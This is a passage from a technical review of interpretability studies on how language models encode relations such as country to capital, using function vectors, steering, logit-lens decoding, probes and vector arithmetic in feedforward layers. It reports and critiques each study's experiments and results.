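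This doesn't conflict with Dumas and colleagues' result for translation, where the output language arrived first, because there it is part of the relation.

It is less clear why these states did not carry over their language when Opiełka and colleagues' French function vectors carried over French. A possible reason is that the language of the answers is part of the pattern in worked examples, while in a factual sentence only the surrounding text indicates it. Fierro and colleagues could also choose a layer before information about the language arrived, whereas a function vector combines the outputs of heads from several layers.

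### Eight wordings of each request

The largest test of wording is in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), which uses eight templates for each of 12 tasks. The templates for capitals include "The capital of France is", "What is the capital of France?" and "capital(France) =". Nadaf tested vectors from each template on the other seven, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 across all 12 tasks and six models. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

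Nadaf's function vectors differ from Todd and colleagues' vectors of the same name. Each is the average final-token state in prompts with five examples minus the average in prompts with the same template but no examples. It therefore includes everything the examples change in that state, not just the outputs of selected heads.

In the base version of Llama, the vectors for capitals gave 66.5% accuracy on their own template and 63.2% on the others. Across the tasks, vectors transferred no better between two templates in the same style, such as two questions, than between templates in different styles.

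However, every template already specifies its task. When Nadaf adds a vector from "The capital of France is" to "What is the capital of Japan?", the second prompt already specifies the relation, so the vector can be useful without carrying it. The vector might only make the model answer immediately in one word instead of continuing the text in some other way.

Without steering, the base version of Llama gave the right capital in only 8% of cases with no examples but in 84% with five, so it could retrieve most of the capitals. Nadaf counted an answer only if it appeared within five tokens. Many of the failures may therefore have occurred because the model continued the prompt differently, rather than because the relation was missing. Adding vectors from other tasks would help separate these explanations.

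For the same reason, the gain over the unsteered model is a fairer measure than accuracy. The next table gives both for the base version of Llama, with gains in percentage points.

| Task | No vector | Same template | Other templates | Gain, same | Gain, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 8% | 66.5% | 63.2% | 59 | 55 |
| Antonym | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 28 | 28 |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 83.3% | 65.6% | 27 | 10 |
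| Past tense | 50% | 89.2% | 79.3% | 39 | 29 |
| Synonym | 20% | 35.7% | 31.6% | 16 | 12 |

When the template changes, the vector keeps nearly all of its accuracy gain on capitals and antonyms but loses almost two thirds of it on translation into Spanish. That loss is easy to miss in the accuracy figures because the template alone produces 56% accuracy on translation.

The vector for capitals also worked less well in the base version of Mistral, where it raised accuracy on its own template only from 14 to 24%. That model scored just 18% with five examples, which is so low for capitals that problems with the prompts or the scoring may be part of the reason.

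Nadaf tried many layers and strengths and reported the best accuracy. Choosing the best result raises the reported accuracy on both the original and the other templates. It could also make a vector that needs a different strength for each wording appear to transfer well.

The averages also hide how much a vector's accuracy depends on the wording of its template. Vectors for capitals, when tested on the templates they came from, ranged in accuracy from 22% for "France's capital city is" to 88% for "country_capital: France →". Vectors that worked well on their own templates usually worked well on others too, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across the six models.

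### Different directions with the same effect

Nearly perpendicular vectors for the same relation don't necessarily mean that the model has two codes. Nadaf tested whether similar directions predict successful transfer between templates. The task a pair of templates belonged to explained 40 to 59% of the variation in accuracy, and adding the cosine similarity of their vectors explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. For capitals alone, the correlation between similarity and transfer ranged from −0.27 in base Gemma to 0.28 in instruction-tuned Mistral.

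*Single-Position Intervention Fails* found a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the internal states for changing a word to upper case and those for judging sentiment, but no transfer between the two tasks.

Simple geometry can explain why cosine similarity is a poor guide. Suppose a vector is the sum of a relation part r and a format part f, all the different parts are perpendicular, and f is three times as long as r. Two vectors for the same relation in different formats then have a cosine similarity of

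|r|² / (|r|² + |f|²) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

although both contain the whole of r. Two vectors for different relations in the same format have a similarity of 0.9. These invented proportions come close to what Opiełka and colleagues observed, with function vectors nearly perpendicular across formats and an average similarity of 0.90 within them.

Opiełka and colleagues go further and argue that function vectors must represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", because a shared relation should appear as a consistent direction that cosine similarity can detect. But the vectors could share a part that is too small to clearly raise their cosine similarity and still large enough to affect the answer.

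Their patching between formats gives some support to this possibility. In Llama 3.1 70B, putting one head's average output from multiple-choice prompts into shuffled English word pairs raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 0.23. Patching from French pairs into English pairs raised it by up to 0.41, but patching from English pairs into multiple-choice questions raised it by at most 0.02. A head's output can therefore carry a usable relation into another format, but it doesn't supply what the model needs to choose a lettered option.

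Differences between the tests explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Nadaf changed the wording but kept the same kind of answer and named the relation in every receiver. Opiełka and colleagues changed the language or form of the answer and used receivers with a competing task. A vector that combines a relation with a format should work well in Nadaf's test and poorly in the other.

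The evidence doesn't settle whether the part of the vector that encodes the relation is the same when the prompt is a sentence as when it is a list of examples. Yang and colleagues found a signal that works in both, but for some tasks it recovered only 10% of performance. Davidson and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompt use mostly different attention heads, but different heads can write the same direction into the residual stream. A direct test would be to identify the part shared by several example formats and remove it while the model processes "The capital of France is". If the model encodes the relation the same way in both kinds of prompt, it should no longer answer "Paris" but should still answer correctly when the prompt asks for the language of France.

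## What can be read from a relation vector

A function vector for capitals can make a model answer "Rome" when the prompt contains only "Italy". The vector might raise the scores of capital cities in general, from which the model then picks the one that fits Italy. Or it might make later layers look up the capital without favouring any city directly. If the vector favours cities, applying the model's output step to it should give their names, but if it only triggers the lookup, the result need not be readable.

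### Words decoded from function vectors

Todd and colleagues decoded their function vectors in this way and listed the five highest-scoring words for each task.

| Task | Words decoded from the vector |
|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Present to past | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
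| Person to sport | basketball, football, soccer, baseball, tennis |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| English to French | fragments such as "masc" and "embr" |

Most of the vectors decode to possible answers, but the antonym vector decodes to words that are closer to a description of the task.

Readable words are a poor guide to whether a vector works, though. The vector for sports decodes to five sports, and the one for sentiment decodes to "positive" and "negative", but adding either to GPT-J had little effect. The French vector decodes to fragments, yet adding it still produced the right translation in about 45% of cases.

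### Rebuilding a vector from its words

To test whether the decoded words are all that matters, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decode to the same words. Let D be the output step and Q = D(v) the probabilities it gives when applied to the function vector v. They kept only the k most likely words, which gives a distribution Q_k, and searched for the vector that best reproduces it:

v̂_k = the vector u that minimises CE(Q_k, D(u))

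CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions agree. The search matched the target distributions almost perfectly. The table shows the accuracy after adding each vector to a prompt without examples.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Capitalise a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
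| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

For four of the six tasks, a vector built from the top 100 words was nearly useless. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector contains information beyond its top words. For French, almost all of that information is in the probabilities across the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, although nobody could recognise the task by reading those probabilities.

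Capitals are the main exception. A vector that mostly promotes city names kept 70% of the original accuracy, so a general push towards likely answers may explain much of the effect for this relation. Oddly, matching every word worked less well than matching 100 words, but part of the difference may be noise because the results varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 percentage points).

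The rebuilt vectors may also have the wrong length. The output step normalises its input, so v and 2v decode to essentially the same words, but they have different effects when added to a middle layer. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from incorrect length rather than missing information about the task.

Even if the relation vector promoted city names, later layers would still have to produce the specific answer, because the same vector has to work for every country. In the South Africa example, the vector promoted "Pretoria" much more strongly than "London".

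Nadaf's function vectors, which are average states with examples minus average states without them, are much harder to read. On average, only 0.3 to 3.5% of the 50 words that a vector promoted most were correct answers to any question in the task, depending on the model. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the past-tense vectors gave 89% accuracy but decoded to fragments such as "deo" and "aday".

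Nadaf takes this as evidence that the vectors are instructions. The subtraction may also be responsible. The prompts without examples already name the relation, as in "The past tense of go is", so subtracting them could remove much of the preference for past-tense verbs. Many of the vectors also come from early layers, where the logit lens often gives nonsense for any state.

### Steering compared with decoding

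Nadaf's main experiment compared steering the model to the correct answer with a vector and decoding that answer from the model's states with the logit lens, across all 72 combinations of task and model. Steering counted as successful if it gave more than 10% accuracy. Decoding counted as successful if, at the best layer, the correct answer was among the lens's ten highest-scoring words in more than 10% of cases. Nadaf applied the lens without steering, to prompts that contained no examples.

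| | Lens finds the answer | Lens does not find it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works | 58 | 10 |
| Steering fails | 3 | 1 |

Steering failed in only three cases where the lens could find the answer, although Nadaf had expected many. More often, steering worked even though the lens couldn't find the answer. One of the largest gaps was for capitals in base Llama, where adding the vector at layer 4 gave an accuracy of 0.880, while the lens never scored above 0.056.

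The 0.880 is for the best of the eight wordings; the average is 0.665. The gap is large either way, but the choice between best and average affects the whole matrix. Nadaf defines successful steering by the average, but the published counts match the best wording. If we use the averages and leave the lens results unchanged, steering works without decoding in 9 cases and decoding works without steering in 8.

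The difference between the two kinds of mismatch therefore nearly disappears. However, all eight cases of decoding without steering involve spelling a word backwards, capitalising it or reversing the sentiment of a phrase, and none involves a factual relation. For sentiment, the lens only had to distinguish positive from negative, so guessing would be right about half the time and a 10% threshold means very little.

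### An answer missing from an unsteered run

The two numbers for capitals come from different runs of the model. Without steering, base Llama named the right capital in only 8% of cases. The lens scored highest, at 0.056, at the last layer, where it is the model's own output step. The low score there means that the model wasn't about to name the capital. There is no reason to expect the answer in a run that doesn't produce it, and its absence isn't evidence of how the vector would work in another run.

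Failing to find the answer with a lens doesn't show that the relation was absent. In Agarwal's experiments, the final-token state at middle layers carried the requested relation before it carried the answer. Using a lens to search only for "Paris" at those layers would find nothing, even if the state specified "capital of". Lu and colleagues found that the top word at layer 16 of a smaller Llama model was often the relation word itself, so a search for "capital" might have succeeded.

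Differences in scoring widen the gap. A steered answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but a lens reading counted only if the answer's first token was among the candidates for the next token. If the model was going to write "the city of Paris", the answer would count only in the steering test.

Nadaf also applied the lens after steering. For capitals in base Llama, the highest score at any later layer was 0.078, and Nadaf concludes that the vector acts through channels the lens can't detect, such as changes in attention. But if the model is about to write "Paris", the lens must find it at the last layer, whatever happened before. Assuming the test included that layer, either the capital usually came later in the five tokens, or the lens was checking the wrong token. (Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "Paris" with and without a space before it.)

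To test whether the lens fails because middle layers use a different format, Nadaf trained a correction for each layer that rescales and shifts each coordinate of the state separately, then applied the lens to the result. This recovered the answer in only 1 of 14 cases (the matrix has 10 cases). The failure is weak evidence that the answer was absent, because the correction can't combine information from different coordinates.

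### A nonlinear probe and its control

A trained probe can find answers in forms that the lens can't read. Nadaf trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units to predict the first token of the answer from the unsteered state. Nadaf used 80% of the inputs to train the probe and tested it on the other 20%, which contained countries or words it hadn't seen.

A network of this size can score well by memorising common answers. To measure this, Nadaf trained an identical control probe on shuffled answers, so that France might always be paired with Tokyo. The real probe counted as successful if it ranked the answer among its top ten words in at least 10% of cases and beat the control by at least 5 percentage points. The table shows the ten cases where steering worked but the lens failed.

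| Model | Task | Lens | Probe | Control | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | Capital | 6% | 40% | 13% | Yes |
| Llama, base | Category of a thing | 2% | 44% | 18% | Yes |
| Llama, instruct | First letter | 5% | 49% | 31% | Yes |
| Gemma, instruct | First letter | 8% | 91% | 35% | Yes |
| Mistral, instruct | Capital | 6% | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Llama, base | First letter | 0% | 33% | 31% | No |
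| Llama, base | Colour of an object | 2% | 82% | 88% | No |
| Gemma, instruct | Colour of an object | 6% | 88% | 93% | No |
| Mistral, instruct | Colour of an object | 7% | 88% | 99% | No |
| Mistral, instruct | Synonym | 9% | 5% | 4% | No |

The probe recovered five of the ten, so a state can contain information about the answer even when the lens fails. Nadaf treats the other five as the strongest evidence for steering without decoding, but the test had little chance of detecting the answer in most of them.

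For example, there are only about eight colours and the probe gets ten guesses, so both the probe and the control can list nearly all the colours without using the state. Comparing the probe with the control correctly prevents a false claim that the probe found the colour, but it leaves the probe no room to do better than the control.

The probe also does poorly on tasks with many different answers, because it learns its output words from scratch and can only give answers that occurred in training. The capital of a new country, for example, usually did not occur in training. In base Gemma, the lens found the capital in 93% of cases and the probe in none. In base Llama, the lens found the past tense in 68% of cases and the probe in 6%. The same limit would explain why the probe fails on synonyms.

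This also makes the success with capitals in base Llama hard to interpret. The probe can only get a new country right if its capital shares a first token with one from training, as San José and San Salvador do. After training on Costa Rica, it might predict "San" for El Salvador because the countries are similar, even if the model had looked up neither capital. The control wouldn't detect this, since shuffling the answers destroys the pattern. The probe worked best at layer 2 of 32, which suggests that it used information about the country and learned part of the mapping from country to capital itself.

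The first-letter result in Gemma is more convincing. The possible answers are few enough to appear in training, but too many for ten guesses to cover, and the probe beat its control by 57 percentage points.

### Mistral and the other models

Steering made answers much easier for the lens to read in Mistral. When Nadaf added the vector for colours to the instruct version, the lens's success rate rose from about 1% to 92%. The rate barely changed on the steerable but undecodable tasks in Llama and Gemma. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral add information about the answer to the state, while those in Llama and Gemma redirect attention or feedforward processing.

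The contrast is less clear across all the tasks. For capitals in the instruct version of Mistral, the lens's success rate rose by only 8 percentage points, much as in Llama. In both versions of Llama, the tasks where steering worked best were generally those where the lens improved most, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. The correlations for Mistral were 0.68 and 0.88.

Nadaf also cites patching results, but these don't separate Mistral from the other models. Patching restored the correct output in 18 to 22% of cases on average in Mistral, compared with 10% in instruct Gemma and 30% in instruct Llama. The models may differ in how they carry out a steered request, but comparing lens scores on selected tasks isn't enough to show that they use two different mechanisms.

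### Naming the relation instead of the answer

Popovič and Färber trained probes to identify the relation, such as "capital of" or "language of", rather than the answer, such as Paris or Tokyo. They gave the model a sentence with two names blanked out and asked it to write the sentence in full. The probes used the model's state just before it wrote the second name, so the model had seen the words that express the relation but hadn't yet written the answer.

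The researchers got their best results by giving the probe each attention head's contribution to that state separately. For each relation, they kept the 3,000 numbers from these contributions that best separated its examples from those of the other relations. In tests with five relations, they compared this method with using the attention layer's whole output.

| Input to the probe | Five examples per relation | One example per relation |
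|---|---|---|
| Separate head contributions | 90–91% | 38–43% |
| Whole attention output | 75–87% | 59–66% |

Separate heads therefore help only when there are enough examples to identify the useful ones. With a single example, many of the selected numbers probably separate the relations by chance.

With 16 relations to choose from, the average F1 score fell to between 67 and 72%. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. Scores differed greatly between relations. These are the four relations with the best scores and the four with the worst in Llama 3.1 8B, with the number of different answers recorded for each in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

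| Relation | F1 score | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 99% | 88 |
| Competition class | 94% | 1,298 |
| Voice type | 91% | 96 |
| Original language of a film or show | 90% | 783 |
| Child | 48% | 1,216,423 |
| Mother | 47% | 371,609 |
| Spouse | 41% | 826,642 |
| Part of | 40% | 576,931 |

Popovič and Färber found that the probes did worse on relations with many possible answers and on relations whose subject and answer are also linked in other ways. They suggest that the model may represent several relations between the same pair at once, in overlapping directions that a linear probe can't separate. Their evidence is correlational, so they don't draw a conclusion about the cause.

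A simpler possibility is that the probes mostly detect the kind of answer. Constellations, voice types and languages are easy to tell apart, whereas mothers, children and spouses are all people. If a probe detected only that the answer was a person and picked among these three relations at random, it would correctly identify about a third of the cases of each. The probes identified 41 to 50%, so they may have had only a little information about which family relation the sentence expressed, although some of their errors may have been predictions of relations outside these three.

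The probes could also rely on words that often accompany a relation. For "crosses", as in a bridge that crosses a river, both "crosses" and "bridge" contributed strongly to the prediction. To test how common this was, Popovič and Färber compared each word's contribution with how characteristic the word was of the predicted relation in the training examples. The average correlation was only about 0.1, and 5 to 8% of errors were clearly consistent with reliance on such words. But almost half of the evidence for the predicted relation came from characteristic words, so these words probably helped.

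Tasks that differ in their rule but not in the kind of answer would give a clearer test. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) provides a simple case, using small transformers trained on sequences from up to 64 Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, and each chain has its own probabilities. Linear decoding showed that the task vector represents how likely each chain is given the sequence so far, not the raw statistics of neighbouring symbols. A model can therefore form a vector that identifies the rule, at least when it is trained on a fixed set of rules.

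The probe results for factual relations in large models are less specific. Popovič and Färber used scores to identify which heads and words drive the probe's decision, but they didn't alter those heads to see whether the model's answer changed. Their probes also had to choose one of the given relations, so the results don't show whether a probe could recognise a sentence that expresses none of them.

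## Vector addition by feedforward layers

A relation could take a simpler form than the vectors described so far. It could be a fixed step, so that adding it to the vector for any country gives the vector for that country's capital. Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, made this idea famous. It learns one vector per word from large amounts of text, and in the resulting space many capitals differ from their countries in roughly the same way:

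Warsaw − Poland + China ≈ Beijing

The difference Warsaw − Poland is an offset. Researchers test it by adding it to another country's vector and checking which word's vector is nearest to the result. The best-known example is king − man + woman, which gives a vector near queen. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) connects this arithmetic with earlier work on analogies such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", but describes its success with words as somewhat fragile. In a large set of analogies produced by people, the arithmetic tended to capture the top answers, but simple similarity measures explained the full range of answers better.

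With word2vec, the experimenter chooses the offset, but a language model completing "The capital of France is" would have to determine it from the word "capital".

### From Poland to Warsaw

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for steps of this kind in models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. They applied the logit lens to the final token after each layer. Their main example uses GPT-2 Medium, whose 24 layers they number from 0 to 23. The prompt contains a question about the capital of Somalia, its answer, and then a question about the capital of Poland. A second version adds a statement of both capitals at the start.

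| Layer | Top word, Warsaw not in the prompt | Top word, Warsaw in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | St | St |
| 15 | Poland | St |
| 16–18 | Poland | Warsaw |
| 19–23 | Warsaw | Warsaw |

When the model has to recall the capital, the final token decodes to the subject for four layers and then abruptly to the answer. Merullo and colleagues describe this as forming the argument of a function and then applying the function. In most of the models they tested, averaging over correctly answered prompts, the subject rose in the ranking and the answer then overtook it at a similar relative depth. They put the switch about two thirds of the way through the network, although it comes somewhat later in the Poland example.

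The feedforward part of layer 19 makes the switch in this example. If x̃ is the state after that layer's attention part, and o is the feedforward output, the new state is

x = x̃ + o

The lens gives "Poland" for x̃ and "Warsaw" for x. Every feedforward layer adds its output to the stream, so this result alone doesn't show that o is an offset. The vector o might encode only Warsaw, which would not help with other countries. If it instead encodes the step from a country to its capital, adding it to a state that represents China should give Beijing.

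### The transplant into meaningless text

To test this, Merullo and colleagues used prompts that led the model to predict a country but did not ask for its capital. Each prompt repeated three random words and a country, as in "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which the model would normally continue with "China". They then replaced the outputs of several late feedforward layers with the vector o from a single capitals prompt, and did the same for two other tasks.

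| Task | Correct answer became the top word | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Lower to upper case | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

On average, the capital moved from around 10th place to around 3rd. For US states, which the researchers included as a harder test, the capital moved from around 17th to 4th. Rankings for regular and irregular verbs improved by similar amounts. Since each vector came from just one prompt, these improvements are good evidence that part of the vector applies to other inputs.

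The low success rates mean that the step is often too weak or imprecise to determine the answer. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals, which seems plausible for such a small model. They also found that the method works less well when the tokenizer splits a word. For example, the vector for upper case has to turn "purple" into "Pur", the first piece of "Purple", which is also the first piece of many other words.

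A vector that raised the scores of all capitals would also help Beijing, because the state already contains information about China. One of the errors, Vienna for Armenia, is what we'd expect from such a vector. To separate the two explanations, we would have to compare the gain for the right capital with the gains for other capitals, as Todd and colleagues did for their function vector and South Africa.

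The intervention is also larger than the example of layer 19 suggests. The best results came from replacing the feedforward outputs of layers 18 to 23 all at once. If x₁₇ is the state before those layers and A is the sum of their attention outputs, the final state is

x₂₃ = x₁₇ + A + 6o

Replacing just one of these outputs raised the answer's rank, but not to first place, and the gain was about the same for every layer from 18 onwards. Merullo and colleagues infer that the model normally makes several similar updates in a row. The top word may therefore switch suddenly from Poland to Warsaw when a gradual change becomes large enough.

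Removing six feedforward outputs may also improve the answer by itself, and comparison with the unmodified model doesn't control for that. For upper case, Merullo and colleagues did compare the transplant with removal alone, using questions about coloured objects whose answers had to begin with a capital letter. The full model scored 41%. Removing roughly the top third of the feedforward layers reduced this to 4.5%, and putting the upper-case vector in their place raised it to 29.5%. Subtracting the vector instead gave 0%, so its direction clearly matters here, as expected for an offset.

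The capitals vector also helps when the prompt has no worked example. When asked for the capital of Poland this way, GPT-2 Medium begins a full sentence with "The", although the lens shows "Poland" at the final token shortly before. Inserting the vector at layers 19 to 23 raised the share of immediate correct answers from 5.6% to 33.0%. In GPT-J, the upper-case transplant worked very well, but the effect was weaker for past tense and barely positive for capital cities. The researchers had to choose the layers by hand for GPT-2 Medium, so the weaker results in GPT-J may reflect a poor choice of layers or a real difference between the models.

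Feedforward layers matter much less when the answer is in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues removed the top 24 feedforward layers from BLOOM, the largest model. Accuracy dropped by 17% when the model only had to copy a colour word from the prompt, but by 73%, to 1%, when it had to capitalise the word. They found similar differences for capital cities and in other models. This fits the right-hand column of the Warsaw table, where the subject never becomes the top word. It is also a reason not to generalise from tasks like ORION's stories to recalled facts.

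### Relations with shared answers

Merullo and colleagues looked for the same sequence, subject and then answer, in six more tasks.

| Task | Example | Accuracy of GPT-2 Medium | Subject appears before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal to kind | anaconda → snake | 30% | No |
| Person to nationality | Balzac → French | 73% | No |
| Country to language | Argentina → Spanish | 71% | No |
| Adjective to its "un-" form | able → unable | 12% | Yes |
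| Verb to third person | become → becomes | 22% | Yes |
| Singular to plural | album → albums | 52% | Only sometimes |

The first three relations aren't one-to-one, because several subjects share an answer. GPT-2 Medium was good at two of them, so inability to do the task doesn't explain the missing pattern there. The model must usually reach "French" for Balzac in some other way, perhaps through attention heads that copy the attribute from the subject's position.

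Simple algebra shows why shared answers cause trouble for an offset v. If Argentina + v and Mexico + v both equalled Spanish, the vectors for Argentina and Mexico would have to be identical. In practice the result only has to be nearer to "Spanish" than to any other word. Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors for the two countries. Then

|e₁| + |e₂| ≥ |Argentina − Mexico|

so a single offset can still work if countries with the same language lie close together. This makes shared answers an obstacle but not an absolute one. Plurals also count against a strict rule, since they are one-to-one and yet mostly didn't show the pattern.

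On this evidence, a model given the four France and Japan prompts might find a country's capital by adding a vector to its representation of the country, but find the language by a different method, even though the two prompts for each country differ by only one word.

### Heads that pass the subject on

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) investigated how the subject gets to the final token and what the feedforward layers then add. The main experiments used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, on 15 wordings of "The capital of France is" and 15 countries. The lens first showed the country clearly at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

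To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's output at the final token with its average over all 225 prompts, which removes the identity of the country. The correct capital's score depended most on head 8 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10. Both attend mainly to the country, and the more they attend to it, the more their output points in the direction that the output step decodes as the country's name (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90). These heads evidently copy "France" to the position of "is".

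Head 8 also helps find the capital. When Lv and colleagues passed its input at the country through the head's output matrices and decoded the result, correct capitals appeared among the top five words. The head even produced some capitals from the country's initial embedding. It was inactive when the prompts asked who developed a product, whereas head 0 of layer 10 was active in several tasks. So the heads that pass the subject on can be specific to a relation, and supplying the subject is not sharply separate from applying the relation.

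Lv and colleagues next split the feedforward output m of each layer into parts, by fitting

m ≈ b + w₀a₀ + … + w₁₁a₁₁ + w_r r

where a₀ to a₁₁ are the outputs of the layer's heads, r is the state entering the layer, and the weights and the vector b are the same for all prompts. A positive weight means that the feedforward layer adds to what a head has written, and a negative one means that it erases some of it. At layer 9, head 8 had the largest positive weight, from which they conclude that the layer amplifies the country's name. But that weight was only 0.08, while the most negative one was −0.64. The layer seems to make the country stand out mainly by removing what other heads wrote.

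The constant part b is the closest equivalent to a word2vec offset, because it doesn't depend on the country. The whole output of layer 10 is almost perpendicular to the output vectors for both the country and the capital, and decoding it alone gives neither. Lv and colleagues therefore projected b onto the plane containing those two vectors and measured its cosine similarity to the direction from country to capital.

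| Model | Layer | Similarity of b to "capital minus country" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10 of 12 | 0.946 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15 of 24 | 0.661 |
| GPT-2 Large | 27 of 36 | 0.821 |
| Llama 2 7B | 19 and 22 of 32 | 0.882 and 0.772 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 19 and 22 of 32 | 0.816 and 0.864 |

These similarities are weaker evidence than they appear because the projection discards everything outside a two-dimensional plane. For a single country, a random direction in that plane would score above 0.946 about one time in ten and above 0.661 about a quarter of the time. High similarity across 15 countries is less likely to be luck, but it doesn't show how much of b lies in the plane. The entire feedforward output of layer 10 in GPT-2 Small scored only 0.361. The vector b also contains whatever the layer adds on every capitals prompt, so measuring how much of it is specific to the relation would require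 the corresponding b from language prompts. For products and developers, the similarity was 0.635, at layer 8.

OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, didn't fit the pattern in the one case that Lv and colleagues analysed closely. For England, the constant part of layer 20 pointed from "England" towards "not" (0.778) and hardly at all towards "London" (0.1). The model was apparently about to generate a statement that the capital of England is not some other place. Lv and colleagues recommend examining each model and layer separately.

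The probability of the answer fell sharply in the last two layers of GPT-2 Small. Merullo and colleagues had thought that the model stops updating once it has the answer, since the answer stays ranked first. Lv and colleagues trace part of the drop to the last feedforward layer, which pushes the state towards common words, and they found a similar push in GPT-2 Medium. The earlier transplant replaced layers 18 to 23 in that model, which removes this push as well as adding the capitals vector. Removing the push may therefore account for part of the gain.

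### What an antonym requires

A fixed offset fails completely on antonyms and on cycles such as the days of the week, so Todd and colleagues could rule it out as an explanation of function vectors. If adding v takes each word to the next in a cycle of n words, adding it n times returns to the first word, so nv = 0 and v = 0. The same argument covers antonyms because a pair of antonyms is a cycle of two words.

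Allowing for approximation can make vector addition work for shared answers, but not for antonyms. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the two directions, then 2v + e₁ + e₂ = 0, so at least one error must be at least as long as the step v itself, however close together the words are.

This argument applies only to a vector that stays the same for every word. A feedforward layer computes a new output for each state, so it could add one vector to "big" and the opposite vector to "small". Models may therefore produce antonyms by addition too, but an experimenter couldn't take the vector from one word and use it for all the others. The "un-" task avoids this problem because it goes in only one direction, from "able" to "unable".

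It also leaves open simple rules other than a step in a fixed direction. One is reflection through a fixed point, y = c − x, where c is a fixed vector. This rule turns "big" into "small" and back again, because c − (c − x) = x.

The two kinds of vector also work at different depths. Function vectors lose almost all effect in the late layers, but Todd and colleagues point out that Merullo and colleagues' feedforward vectors are most effective there and do little in early layers. One natural interpretation is that a function vector specifies an operation, while the feedforward vector is part of the operation's result.

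### Arithmetic in part of the state

The state at a word contains the word's spelling, grammar and position as well as its meaning, and this other information can obscure an offset between meanings. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tried to separate meaning from the other information in Llama 2 7B, using two groups of attention heads from their earlier work. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of an earlier word, and token induction heads copy its exact form.

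A head's value matrix V and output matrix O determine what it takes from a state and writes to the stream. Feucht and colleagues added up the products of these matrices for 80 concept heads:

L = O₁V₁ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

They ran each word through the model after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to Athens", saved its state at one layer and multiplied the state by L. The test was whether

L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China)

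was nearer to L(Beijing) than to the vector for any other word in the task. On analogies of this kind, accuracy was 80%, compared with 47% for the untransformed states. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself after five worked examples.

Summing all the attention heads worked less well on most tasks than summing only the concept heads. The transformation worked just as well when the researchers kept only 256 of its 4,096 dimensions. The token heads were better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Both kinds of head worked for plural nouns, but only the token heads worked for verb forms such as "searches", perhaps because the verb ending has more to do with grammar than with meaning. Pairs such as "possible" and "impossible" failed, as expected from the antonym argument.

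Reaching 80% is easier than it may seem because the candidates are only the words in the task, not the model's whole vocabulary. More importantly, the experimenters do the arithmetic themselves, on states from separate sentences that don't require the model to name a capital. The result shows that Llama's states contain a fairly consistent offset between countries and capitals, in a part of the state that attention heads can copy, but not that Llama uses the offset to answer questions.

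Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, took their states from the prompt itself. They gave six models, with 6 to 32 billion parameters, five worked examples of a task and a new question. They then found the 30 directions along which the model's states varied most, and for each direction and layer fitted

a ≈ αq + βs + γ

Here q, s and a are the positions, along that direction, of the query word (France), the separator before the answer (a colon) and the answer (Paris). For the three best-fitting directions, the average R² (1 is a perfect fit) was 0.89 to 0.99 for capitals and 0.65 to 0.99 across all six tasks. With the answers shuffled, it was about 0.01.

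R² measures how well the formula predicts one coordinate of the answer's state, not accuracy, and the three best fits come from a search over 30 directions at every layer. A direction could also fit well for reasons unrelated to capitals. For instance, it might encode which example a word belongs to, which is the same for an example's query, separator and answer. Shuffling the answers would remove that link too.

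Another problem is that the model predicts the answer at the separator, so in late layers the separator's state s may already contain "Paris". The formula would then recover the answer from s without calculating anything. Lee and Vijayan found that the fit was poor in early layers and improved later, as we'd expect if this were happening.

The weight α on the query is free, so the formula is more general than an offset, which requires α = 1 and constant other terms. With α = −1 the formula is a reflection, which can represent antonyms. This is probably why scores on the antonym task could reach 0.86 to 0.97 here even though the parallelogram test fails on opposites.

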